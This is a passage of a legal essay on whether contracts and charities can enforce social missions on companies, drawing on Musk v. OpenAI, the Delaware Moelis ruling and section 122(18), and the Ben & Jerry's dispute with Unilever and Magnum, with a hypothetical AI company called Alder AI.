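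There was a lot of evidence that Musk knew about the change earlier than he claimed. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but when the press reported on the subsidiary that March, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020 he complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His best reply to this evidence was that the change happened gradually, and that nobody had told him how much the charity had transferred. Before the trial he said he discovered the change in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, but at the trial he said it was in 2022.

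The verdict form, which Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, goes through question by question, told jurors to stop if they found both claims late. They therefore left these questions unanswered:

- whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, and on what conditions
- whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman broke those conditions or unfairly profited
- whether Musk's delay had also harmed the defendants, a separate defense called laches
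- whether Musk's own misconduct should bar him from relief, the defense of "unclean hands"
- whether Microsoft helped with any breach

The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By May 26 his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). The appeal looks difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on questions of fact, such as when someone should have known something.

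Her ruling on standing is the most useful part of the case for other donors, but it is a fairly weak precedent. A federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind the state's courts, and if the appeal goes ahead, OpenAI can argue again that Musk had no right to sue.

### What a written gift agreement would have changed

Suppose that Musk's first payment had come with a signed letter saying that OpenAI would not transfer technology developed with his money to a for-profit company, and that if it did, it would pay the value of the gift to a named university. This would have been a restricted gift, meaning one that the charity may use only on the donor's terms. (The donor-advised funds would probably have had to sign as well, since they owned the money by the time it reached OpenAI.)

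The letter would have answered the question the judge had to send to trial, whether Musk attached any conditions. It would also have been hard for Microsoft to ignore, because a signed letter in OpenAI's files would have given Microsoft's lawyers something definite to ask about. OpenAI stated in its agreements with Microsoft that the deals would not break its obligations to anyone else, and in a 2018 email Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

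A written contract would also have given Musk more time to sue. California generally allows four years for claims on a written contract, but the limit on his unjust enrichment claim was two years because it applies to obligations that are not in writing. Still, he sued in August 2024, more than four years after the charity moved its staff and technology in 2019. A better contract would have required OpenAI to notify Musk before each transfer and treated each one as a separate breach. The deadline for suing over a 2023 transfer, for example, would then not have depended on what he knew in 2019.

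But the letter would not have given Musk control of OpenAI. A restriction on a gift normally covers only the money given and what the charity does with it. Musk's expert valued his contribution at up to $109 billion, on the theory that it had grown with the company, but a court enforcing the letter might well have ordered OpenAI to pay the university $38 million, which it could now easily afford, and left the restructuring alone. To stop the conversion, Musk would have needed OpenAI to promise not to convert and to agree that a court could order it to keep that promise.

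### A competitor as the enforcer

Tallarita doubts that better drafting would fully solve the problem. He says a detailed contract could ban particular transactions, such as selling assets to for-profit firms, but it could not specify whom to hire as chief executive or how to balance money against safety in unforeseen situations. A company with too many restrictions also could not compete. The board must therefore keep a lot of discretion, and someone has to oversee it, but attorneys general are too busy and short of staff to do this well. He concludes that AI companies should give outsiders both the legal power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it, though he concedes that such an arrangement may be impossible to design.

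Musk comes close to the outsider Tallarita describes. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had standing, he could afford as many lawyers as he needed, and as the founder of xAI he stood to gain if OpenAI lost. Brockman's notes and the Microsoft emails became public because Musk's lawyers forced the other side to hand them over, which a poorer or less determined plaintiff might not have managed.

But his incentive did not make him sue on time. Between 2019 and 2022, when OpenAI was building its for-profit business and he could have met the deadlines, he had not yet founded xAI. He sued the year after founding xAI. He says he sued then because he learned the truth late, but the jury did not accept this. A less flattering explanation is that he had little to gain from the case until he became a competitor.

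A competitor also benefits from harm to the company, whether or not the mission benefits. Removing Altman and Brockman would have helped xAI even if their successors had cared less about safety. Musk's commitment to the principle was also questionable, since xAI had given up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, between his two lawsuits against OpenAI. xAI separately sued OpenAI, claiming that it had induced an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets, and another judge dismissed that claim in June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

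Even so, courts need not turn competitors away. Tallarita argues, following James Madison, that institutions should use selfish motives because they cannot count on good ones, and a judge can direct the results toward the mission. Gonzalez Rogers worried that Musk would use the trial to enrich himself, and Musk promised not to seek an award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). The promise resolved who would get the money, but it did not stop him from settling the case for something xAI wanted. A competitor with a contractual right over a company's mission could likewise release the company from its obligation in exchange for something the competitor wanted.

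It seems better to give the power to enforce a promise to someone who gains only when the company breaks it. The gift to UCLA did something like this. If UCLA failed to meet the conditions, the endowment would go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco, or to another in the state, so those schools had a financial reason to notice that the professorship was empty. Even so, the donor was the one who sued.

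## The Moelis case: whether a Delaware board can sign away its own discretion

Musk's main problem was that he had no signed contract, but a charity with a clear one could still lose. Delaware law protects directors' power to make decisions like whether to release a model. A promise such as "we will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it" takes that decision away from people who may not become directors for another ten years. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down most of a company's agreement with its founder for this reason. The legislature changed the law within six months, and in January 2026 the state's supreme court reversed the judge without deciding whether he had been right.

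### The board's power to manage

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors must manage a company's business or direct the people who do, unless the statute itself or the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore limit the directors' discretion, and OpenAI's charter has a clause that limits it on safety. It is much less clear how far a company can limit its directors by contract.

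A board can sign contracts that limit its later choices, even though section 141(a), taken literally, would forbid almost every contract. Delaware's supreme court has said that a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. Similarly, a company that agrees to buy all its chips from one supplier gives up the freedom to buy them from another, and nobody thinks this is illegal.

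But Delaware courts have refused to enforce some contracts that restricted directors too much. In *Abercrombie v. Davies*, six stockholders agreed that the eight directors they had chosen would vote as a block, and that an arbitrator would decide their vote if fewer than seven of them agreed. The judge held, in a test courts still use, that stockholders cannot remove "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment.

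### What Moelis's company agreed to

Ken Moelis founded an investment bank in 2007 and listed it on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him and three entities he controlled. It barred the board from taking 18 kinds of action without his prior written approval, including:

- borrowing more than $20 million
- adopting the annual budget
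- appointing or removing senior officers
- merging with another company
- amending the charter
- changing the company's name

The agreement also let Moelis propose a majority of the directors. The board had to recommend his candidates to the stockholders, replace any who left with people he chose, and give his candidates a proportionate number of seats on every committee.

Just after the listing, Moelis controlled 96.8% of the votes, so he hardly needed a contract. By 2024 he had sold stock and cut this to 40.4%, but he kept his approval rights as long as he met certain conditions, such as holding at least 5% of the main class of shares. The board could not end the agreement by itself. It even needed Moelis's approval to dismiss him as chief executive, though the company's lawyers said nobody had intended this.

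A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, sued Moelis & Company in March 2023. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery ruled mostly in the fund's favor.

### Governance arrangements and commercial contracts

The company argued that this agreement was like any other contract, so if the court could strike it down for restricting the board, no loan or supply agreement would be safe. Laster compared this to the paradox of the heap, which holds that because no single grain of wheat turns a small pile into a heap, there can be no heaps. Courts still manage to draw lines in such cases. He reviewed the earlier cases and found that all the successful challenges concerned companies' internal affairs, and that no decision had cast serious doubt on an ordinary commercial contract.

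Laster therefore asked whether the agreement was part of the company's internal governance and, if so, whether it restricted the directors too much under *Abercrombie*. He listed seven factors for telling the two kinds of contract apart, none of them decisive:

| Factor | Governance arrangement | Commercial contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Often a section of corporation law on internal matters, such as voting agreements | The general power to make contracts |
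| The other party | A director, officer or stockholder | A supplier, customer or lender |
| What the terms regulate | How insiders may authorize the company to act | The company's dealings with outsiders |
| What the company gets | Hard to identify | Goods, services or money |
| Purpose of the restrictions | Control | Protecting the exchange, such as a lender's repayment |
| Usual remedy | A court order | Damages |
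| Duration | Long or indefinite, and hard for the company to end | Limited, or open to termination |

Moelis's agreement was a governance arrangement by every measure. When Laster asked what the company had received in return, its lawyers could cite only the conditions on Moelis's rights and his separate employment agreement.

The approval rights also failed the *Abercrombie* test, because together they covered nearly everything a board does. The company said Moelis had never used them. Laster thought this showed how well they worked, since directors don't make a proposal when they expect a refusal.

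Laster struck down the approval rights as a group, along with the rules on recommending candidates, filling vacancies, board size and committee seats. Moelis kept the right to propose candidates and have the company nominate them. Laster did not decide whether a shorter list of approval rights would be valid, which is the question a mission contract would usually raise. The earlier cases are not very encouraging. In one, the court struck down even an agreement among four trustees of a nonprofit corporation on their successors and the size of their board.

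Moelis could have obtained most of these rights lawfully by putting them in the charter. Laster pointed out that the board could still do this by issuing Moelis a single "golden share" that carried them. Anthropic used this method for its Trust and its founders.

### What section 122(18) allows

Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature responded quickly. According to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*, it passed amendments in July 2024 that took effect on August 1. One of them, the new section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, overrides section 141(a) for contracts between a company and its stockholders.

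The other party must be a current or prospective stockholder, or someone who owns shares through a broker or other intermediary, and must make the contract in that capacity. The section doesn't set a minimum holding. The company can promise not to take particular actions, to get the approval of particular people or bodies first, or that its board will or won't do something. In return, the company must receive at least the minimum consideration set by its board, which can be as little as the stockholder's agreement to do or not do something.

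A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it in a charter. A term does not create a conflict merely because the statute or the charter gives the board power over the matter, since otherwise section 141(a) would make every such contract unenforceable. Most of Moelis's approval rights would probably be valid if he signed the agreement today.

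The rule about conflicts with the charter may let a company escape a promise to a stockholder. Suppose a company promises a stockholder not to release untested models, and its founders then amend the charter to forbid any outside condition on releases. The promise now conflicts with the charter and seems unenforceable. A careful stockholder would therefore also make the company promise not to propose such an amendment. Moelis had this protection, because his list covered all charter amendments.

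### The Supreme Court's ruling

The company appealed, and on January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court held that the pension fund had sued too late under the doctrine of laches, which bars claims after an unreasonable delay.

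Laches applies only if the agreement was voidable, meaning valid until somebody successfully challenged it. If it was void, it never had any legal effect, and a delay in suing could not make it valid. Laster had held that the agreement was void because it violated section 141(a). The supreme court disagreed because Moelis could have had the same rights through the charter. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges*, a challenger must now show there were "no lawful means" of achieving the arrangement. The fund had three years from the 2014 signing to sue, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains, so it was about six years late. It also lost the $6 million the lower court had awarded for its lawyers.

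The supreme court did not decide whether the agreement's terms were valid and avoided the substance of section 122(18), according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). It therefore neither approved nor rejected Laster's distinction between governance and commerce. In *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* (May 2026), the justices described his decision as reversed "on other grounds" and quoted part of its reasoning. His test doesn't bind other judges, but anyone drafting a contract that section 122(18) does not cover would be unwise to ignore it.

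The ruling helps mission contracts by limiting the time for attacking them. If no stockholder challenges the terms within three years, a later challenge to the terms themselves will probably fail, but a stockholder might still challenge a particular use of them. The plaintiff in *BRP Group* tried this and lost, partly because nobody had ever used the approval rights she complained about. If a charity did block a release, a stockholder could argue that the three years began that day.

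The company might also raise section 141(a) itself when the charity sues. Laster describes several boards that used the section to escape restrictions they disliked. The supreme court's ruling concerned a stockholder's late claim, and delay might not prevent a company from using the same argument as a defense.

### Three promises to a charity

Suppose Alder AI, the hypothetical public benefit corporation, promises a charity that it will not release any model until an outside laboratory has tested it. The legal basis for the promise depends on the charity's relationship to Alder.

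If the charity owns no shares, section 122(18) doesn't apply. Alder has general powers to make contracts and give money to charity, but these do not override section 141(a). Under Laster's factors, the promise would look commercial in one respect, because the charity is an outsider. Most of the other factors suggest a governance arrangement, because Alder gets little in return, the whole purpose is to control releases, the charity would want a court order more than damages, and the promise has no end date.

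The court would then have to decide whether the promise restricts the directors too much. The timing of a release is one of the most important decisions an AI company's board makes, but a testing requirement leaves that decision with the board once the test is finished. Delaware's supreme court has made a similar distinction for bylaws, which can regulate how directors reach a decision but not what they decide. The court could well uphold a narrow testing requirement, but it would probably strike down a general veto over releases.

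Replacing the veto with a huge payment for breach might not help. In a case about a chief executive who would receive up to $1 billion if stockholders replaced two directors, the court accepted that a payment could be large enough to take away the board's freedom in practice.

If the charity buys a single share, the same promise comes under section 122(18). One share costs far less than the $2 million of shares that a stockholder needs to sue Anthropic over its mission. A prospective stockholder also qualifies, so the charity could sign first and buy the share later.

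Alder could still argue that the charity signed as a charity and not as a stockholder. The contract should therefore state that the charity signs as a stockholder and record something it gives up in that role, such as the right to sell its share for some years. The charity would lose the share if a buyer of Alder paid off all the stockholders in cash. The promise would probably survive, because the charity was a stockholder when it signed, but the contract should state that it survives.

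Now suppose that the charity owns no shares but has developed a method for training models, which it licenses to Alder. The license forbids Alder to release any model trained with the method until the laboratory has tested it. This is an ordinary commercial contract. Alder gets something it wants, the restriction governs the use of the charity's own technology, and Alder can avoid it by training its models in another way. However, Alder could train its most dangerous model in another way, and the license wouldn't cover it. The charity also couldn't attach any restriction it liked to a license. If it licensed a minor piece of software in exchange for a veto over Alder's budget, a court would probably treat the veto as governance.

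So a charity doesn't have to be a stockholder, but without a share it needs a real commercial exchange. The license is legally secure for models that use the charity's technology. For a promise that covers all of Alder's models, the single share is clearly the best of the three, because the legislature has expressly authorized such promises to stockholders. A charity with useful technology could license it to Alder and also hold a share.

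It would be a mistake for the charity to rely on another stockholder's agreement with the company instead of holding a share itself. Section 122(18) lets a company promise a stockholder that it will get a third party's approval, so Alder could agree with its founders to consult the charity before each release. But Alder and the founders could then cancel that agreement without the charity's consent, unless the contract gave the charity its own right to enforce it.

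### Whether directors can escape their duties by contract

Many law professors opposed section 122(18) while it was still a bill. They worried mainly that a board could use it to escape fiduciary duty. If one board can sign away a decision for all its successors, later directors can blame the contract for a bad result, and the outsider who made the decision may owe the stockholders no fiduciary duty. The board can also do this without a stockholder vote, which a charter amendment would normally need.

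The drafters replied in the bill's official synopsis that the section does not relieve directors of their fiduciary duties. These duties apply when directors decide to sign a contract and when they decide whether to perform or break it. A Delaware judge had taken a similar view in *Sample v. Morgan*, where a company had promised a buyer of its stock not to issue more shares for five years without the buyer's consent. The judge thought courts should control such promises through fiduciary duty instead of declaring them illegal under section 141(a).

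This is a good answer for the directors who sign the contract, but it is less convincing for those who come later. Delaware judges have rejected the idea that fiduciary duty gives directors "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts", and under section 122(18) a company that breaks its promise faces the usual contract remedies. If a court orders Alder to wait for the laboratory, the directors' continuing duty to think for themselves makes little difference. Stockholders lose something, but a mission contract that later directors could leave whenever their judgment changed would be worthless to the charity.

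The directors of a public benefit corporation could fairly easily justify signing, because they already have to weigh the public benefit. Directors of an ordinary company would have to explain how the promise helps stockholders, perhaps by attracting staff or customers.

The directors' duty when they sign the contract still matters, because founders could use a charity to keep control, as Moelis used his agreement. Alder's founders might give a friendly charity the right to approve any merger or new chief executive, and describe this as protecting the mission. If the directors agreed to keep their jobs, they would breach their duty of loyalty, and a stockholder could ask the court to cancel the contract. After the supreme court's ruling, that stockholder would be wise to sue within three years.

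## Ben & Jerry's: a social mission written into a merger agreement

In 2000 the founders of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, used a contract to protect a board from its stockholder, the reverse of what Ken Moelis's contract did. Unilever, a consumer goods group, was about to acquire the company, and the merger agreement put Ben & Jerry's social mission in the hands of independent directors who would choose their own successors. This worked for about twenty years. By late January 2026 all the independent directors had gone, and in August a federal judge ruled that they could not enforce the agreement on Ben & Jerry's behalf. Only Ben & Jerry's itself could enforce most of it, and to do so it would have had to sue its own parent company.

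### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it was known for its political campaigns as well as its ice cream. Unilever (2000) valued its offer for the company at $326 million. Ben & Jerry's had sales of $237 million the year before. Cohen's *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), a court filing, includes the merger agreement. The parties were Ben & Jerry's, Unilever's American subsidiary Conopco, and a shell company that existed only to carry out the merger. New York law governs the agreement.

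Most of the promises about the mission are in section 6.14. It set up a board of eleven: seven independent directors, two directors chosen by an investment firm called Meadowbrook Lane, one chosen by Conopco, and the chief executive. The independent directors served one-year terms, but each year a majority of them named the candidates for their seats, and Conopco had to elect those candidates. Conopco could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said that Unilever could not get rid of the board by waiting.

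The agreement divided power over the company as follows:

- The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark, if a majority reasonably found the step inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.
- Conopco had primary responsibility for finance, operations and everything else that section 6.14 did not give to the board. It had the last word on the annual business plan.
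- Conopco also appointed and dismissed the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith.

Ben & Jerry's also had to give charity a minimum of $1.1 million a year, an amount that rose with inflation and ice cream sales. The board decided how much of this went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity. The Foundation could receive money only if it kept broadly the same purpose, its trustees did not disparage Ben & Jerry's, and Conopco found any new trustees reasonably satisfactory. After ten years the contributions would continue unless the Foundation's activities and performance ceased to be "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

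Section 9.07 sets out who can enforce the agreement apart from the companies that signed it:

| Promise | Outsiders who can enforce it |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on removing independent directors | Anyone who was a director just before the breach |
| Election of the independent directors' candidates | The same directors, and the rejected candidate |
| The board's responsibility for the mission and the brand | Nobody |
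| Consultation before replacing the chief executive | Nobody |
| Annual charitable contributions | Nobody |
| A single payment of $5 million to the Foundation in 2000 | The Foundation |
| No large job cuts for two years, a base in Vermont for five, and a livable wage | Jeffrey Furman and Henry Morgan, acting jointly |
| A $5 million fund for socially minded suppliers | Furman and Morgan, acting jointly |

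The drafters knew how to give outsiders the right to sue. Furman and Morgan could sue to protect the jobs in Vermont, and Conopco had to pay their reasonable legal fees. Anyone with this right also had to sign any amendment to the promise they could enforce. But nobody received such a right over the social mission, and the Foundation could enforce only a payment that was due before the merger took effect.

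Ben & Jerry's was a party to the agreement and could sue in its own name, so this may not have looked like a gap in April 2000. But once the merger closed, Ben & Jerry's was a wholly owned subsidiary. The agreement also put a long mission statement into the company's charter, but a charter is mainly for stockholders to enforce, and the only stockholder was now a subsidiary of Unilever.

### The dispute over Israeli settlements

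For two decades the directors and Unilever settled their differences in private. The directors say they used their authority often in those years, preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting a standard that excluded genetically modified ones. These examples are one side's account, from a brief the directors filed with the Foundation (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Still, Unilever accepted the arrangement for a long time without a court order.

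In July 2020 the board resolved unanimously that management should plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory. Even Unilever's appointee voted in favor, according to Ben & Jerry's *First Amended Complaint* (2025). The company announced the decision a year later. Unilever responded that it had always recognized the board's right to make decisions about the social mission.

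Tolerating the decision was expensive for Unilever. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and consumers boycotted both companies. In June 2022 Unilever announced that it had sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to Avi Zinger, whose company already made and sold the ice cream there under license. The sale allowed Zinger to keep selling it in the settlements. Ben & Jerry's directors had not agreed to the sale, and in July they sued on behalf of themselves and the company.

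They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to block the deal until the case was over. Judge Andrew Carter refused in August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, Just Food reported. Yet the parties had agreed in section 9.10 of the merger agreement that any breach would cause "irreparable damage" and would entitle them to an injunction. Courts treat such a clause as evidence but decide the question themselves. A charity that wants to stop the release of an AI model should therefore have its evidence of harm ready, however strongly the contract is worded.

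The two sides settled in December 2022. Ice cream sales continued in Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. In return, Unilever promised to respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission. It also promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian organizations, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose in consultation with Unilever. In an August 2023 amendment, Unilever added $20 million over ten years for Canaan Fair Trade, a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

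The settlement improved the directors' legal position because they signed it alongside Ben & Jerry's, which made them parties to this contract with their own right to enforce it.

### How the independent board came to an end

The settlement held for about a year. According to the directors, Unilever blocked four public statements connected with the war in Gaza between December 2023 and September 2024, starting with a call for a ceasefire. It also objected to several of the organizations Mittal had chosen. The directors sued again in November 2024. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's. Fortune (2024) reported that Unilever's chief executive at the time had said Unilever took no position on the war but that the Ben & Jerry's board "sometimes" gave its views.

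The directors later added more complaints. In January 2025 Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice cream business, blocked an Inauguration Day post because it named Donald Trump. In March Unilever told the board it intended to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, and gave the directors four days to respond. They say ter Kulve had told Stever to fix the board and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily. Greenfield resigned from the company that September and wrote in his letter that the merger agreement had been supposed to protect the mission "in perpetuity" (Fortune, 2025).

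Unilever also ordered an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the first in 24 years, and withheld most of the money due in May 2025 until the audit was finished. The Foundation had received more than $68 million from the company by then. Mittal was one of the Foundation's trustees. The Foundation says the audit was a pretext for attacking her, that it found no wrongdoing, and that Unilever never handed over the report. The company's press release, carried by Barchart, described the audit as a matter of good governance before the ice cream business became independent. In court, the defendants said the audit had found deficiencies.

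Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands into a new company, as van den Hoek recounts in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025). The Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive, became independent on December 6, 2025. It had told investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed.

Within ten days Magnum introduced new rules on who could sit on the Ben & Jerry's board. Nobody who had served for more than nine years could continue, which ruled out Mittal and two others. The remaining directors had to agree to a code of conduct that, they say, would have given Magnum access to their personal phones. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former employee whom the independent directors had chosen, although ter Kulve had already called his appointment "excellent news". By January 23, 2026, six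 of the eight directors had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The two who stayed had links to the parent company or Unilever.

Magnum says it didn't remove anyone, because it lawfully amended the bylaws and some directors then became ineligible. But the merger agreement contains no term limit, and its definition of an "Ineligible Director" covers only people on the board in April 2000 who tried to obstruct the merger. If the owner could add any eligibility rule it liked, the ban on removing directors would be worthless. The directors have the better argument on term limits. Magnum has a stronger argument on the code of conduct, since section 6.14 requires directors to follow Unilever's code, though it doesn't list expulsion as the penalty for refusing.

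Magnum offered to resume the Foundation's funding on new conditions, including term limits for trustees and restrictions on criticizing Magnum. The Foundation asked to join the lawsuit in December 2025, and the court agreed in March 2026 (McQuiston, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Mittal filed a separate defamation suit against Unilever the same month.

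### Who can sue for Ben & Jerry's

By the summer of 2026, the main question was who could decide whether Ben & Jerry's sued its owner. Normally a company's board decides this, and the independent directors had held a majority when they filed the case. But section 6.14, which never mentions lawsuits, gave Conopco every responsibility it did not give to the board.

The defendants argued that only the parent company, or the chief executive it appoints, could bring a claim in Ben & Jerry's name. According to the directors, Unilever first said that only Unilever could do so, and added the chief executive to its argument after replacing Stever.

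The directors replied that "primary responsibility" for the mission must include the power to defend it in court, because otherwise Unilever's promise could be enforced only if Unilever sued itself. New York courts try to avoid reading a contract in a way that makes a promise illusory, meaning that the party who made it can choose whether to keep it. The directors also pointed out that the agreement lets the board block certain actions by the chief executive, and that he would be unlikely to sue himself if he went ahead anyway.

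Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled on August 21. He dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, as Stempel, in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, reported for Reuters. Castel held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The dismissed claims were mostly about how Ben & Jerry's operates. These disputes survived:

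- the unpaid $2.5 million that the 2022 settlement set aside for human rights and humanitarian organizations
- a missed payment of $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers under the settlement's amendment
- the directors' challenge to the new eligibility rules

The directors can pursue the payments only for themselves, not for Ben & Jerry's. The defendants had agreed that these claims could go ahead for now, so their survival is little evidence of their strength. But both concern fixed sums in a contract that the directors had signed, which is probably not a coincidence. The challenge to the eligibility rules fits section 9.07, which lets individual directors enforce the limits on their removal. The Foundation seems to have lost all its claims. It had argued, quite plausibly, that "reasonably acceptable" is a standard a judge can apply and doesn't allow the company to stop paying whenever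 it likes, but the Foundation had no right to enforce the clause, so the argument could not help it.

The ruling looks right on the wording. The agreement names people to enforce the livable wage policy but nobody to enforce the social mission, so it is hard to infer a right to enforce the mission. But the directors were also right about the consequences, because on this reading most of section 6.14 has had no independent enforcer since the merger closed. Unilever kept these promises for two decades because it chose to or because it feared bad publicity.

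Castel also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. The plaintiffs had objected because the merger agreement forbids either side to transfer its obligations without the other's consent. Magnum took on the obligations, so they formally survived the separation, but the independent directors stayed less than two months under the new owner.

Magnum welcomed the decision and said the Ben & Jerry's brand was thriving. Cohen had already turned to public pressure. He told Fortune (2026) that against an opponent with unlimited money for lawyers, "you need to play in the court of public opinion instead". He is calling for a boycott of Ben & Jerry's, and has threatened to extend it to Magnum's other brands unless Magnum sells Ben & Jerry's to investors who share the brand's mission.

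A charity that signs a contract with Alder AI in its own name avoids the problem that defeated the directors, because someone who buys all of Alder's shares does not get the charity. But the charity must also stay independent in other ways. Nobody owns the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, and it has its own trustees, yet it relied on the company for funding, and the agreement gave the company a say in choosing new trustees. When the dispute grew serious, the company used that funding to demand changes to the foundation.

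### Whether mission guardians do more harm than good

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply this history to AI companies. It focuses on what it calls guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little to protect the mission, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and nobody can design a bonus that rewards progress toward a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. Guardians may therefore cause "double trouble", harming both investors and the mission.

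Fried and Reiter have found three companies with guardians of this kind whose missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not remove the guardians at the first two, and both companies had what Fried and Reiter call meltdowns. OpenAI's was the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic has not had one so far, which they suggest may be because a supermajority could remove its guardians.

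The harm to investors in the Ben & Jerry's case has been put at billions of dollars. During the fight over sales in Israeli settlements, Unilever lost far more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. The directors wanted to end those sales as part of the company's mission. Before they acted, the Israeli business depended on a license that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew, but afterwards Zinger had the right to sell the ice cream there permanently.

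Fried discloses that he has worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers. He does not say which dispute it was or which side hired him. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but most of it rests on public events.

The investor losses are the least convincing part. Unilever's market value fell during the dispute, but the dispute may not have caused the fall, because Unilever had other problems at the time. Its unsuccessful £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, in January 2022, also upset investors. Staying neutral also lost Unilever sales in Indonesia and other Muslim-majority countries because of anger over the war in Gaza. Some investors value the activism, including Whitney Nguyen of the investment firm NorthStar, who told Reuters that the social mission "is the brand equity" and that the new owner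 had dismantled it. But the divestments by American states were plainly a response to the board's decision, so investors were harmed, though it is uncertain how much.

Fried and Reiter are right that the directors failed to stop sales in the settlements. But the directors did get Unilever to promise $25 million for human rights groups and Palestinian farmers, a large sum for a company that sold for $326 million, though Unilever has not paid all that was due. The later loss of the board is stronger evidence for their thesis, because directors who had picked fewer fights might still be in office, protecting the ingredients and the factory in Vermont.

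But the same events can also be explained by these guardians having too little power. Fried and Reiter call them "fully insulated" because investors had no agreed way to dismiss them. Yet Unilever sold the Israeli business without their consent and, by their account, blocked their statements and cut off the charity they funded. The new owner then changed the rules, which forced them out. Castel's ruling, three months after the paper appeared, confirmed that they could not sue in the company's name to prevent most of this. Ben & Jerry's therefore shows what happens when guardians can announce a decision but cannot make the owner comply, and it is much weaker evidence about guardians who can enforce their decisions.

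This reply addresses only half of the thesis. If the directors could have enforced their decision, the mission would have fared better, but Unilever's investors might have lost even more. An AI company's investors have far more money at stake than Unilever had in ice cream, and they would be right to worry about an outside body with a broad, enforceable veto.

Much of the danger came from how broad the mission was. The directors were responsible for a social mission whose objectives could "evolve from time to time", and neither they nor Unilever could have known in 2000 that it would cover sales in the West Bank. A charity whose only right is to insist that an outside laboratory tests each model has far fewer ways to surprise investors, but it would also be less useful if the models turned out to be dangerous in a way the test didn't measure.

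## Hospital sales, vaccine investments and land: charities that enforce contracts

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation could not make Unilever keep paying it, because the merger agreement gave it no right to sue over the annual contributions. Other charities have obtained that right. In Missouri, a court ordered HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, to pay a health foundation $188 million for breaking a promise, stated in dollars, about hospitals it had bought from a nonprofit. HCA later bought a nonprofit hospital system in North Carolina, and it is still fighting a lawsuit over its promises there, which used looser terms like "generally consistent".

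### Kansas City: a promise to spend $450 million

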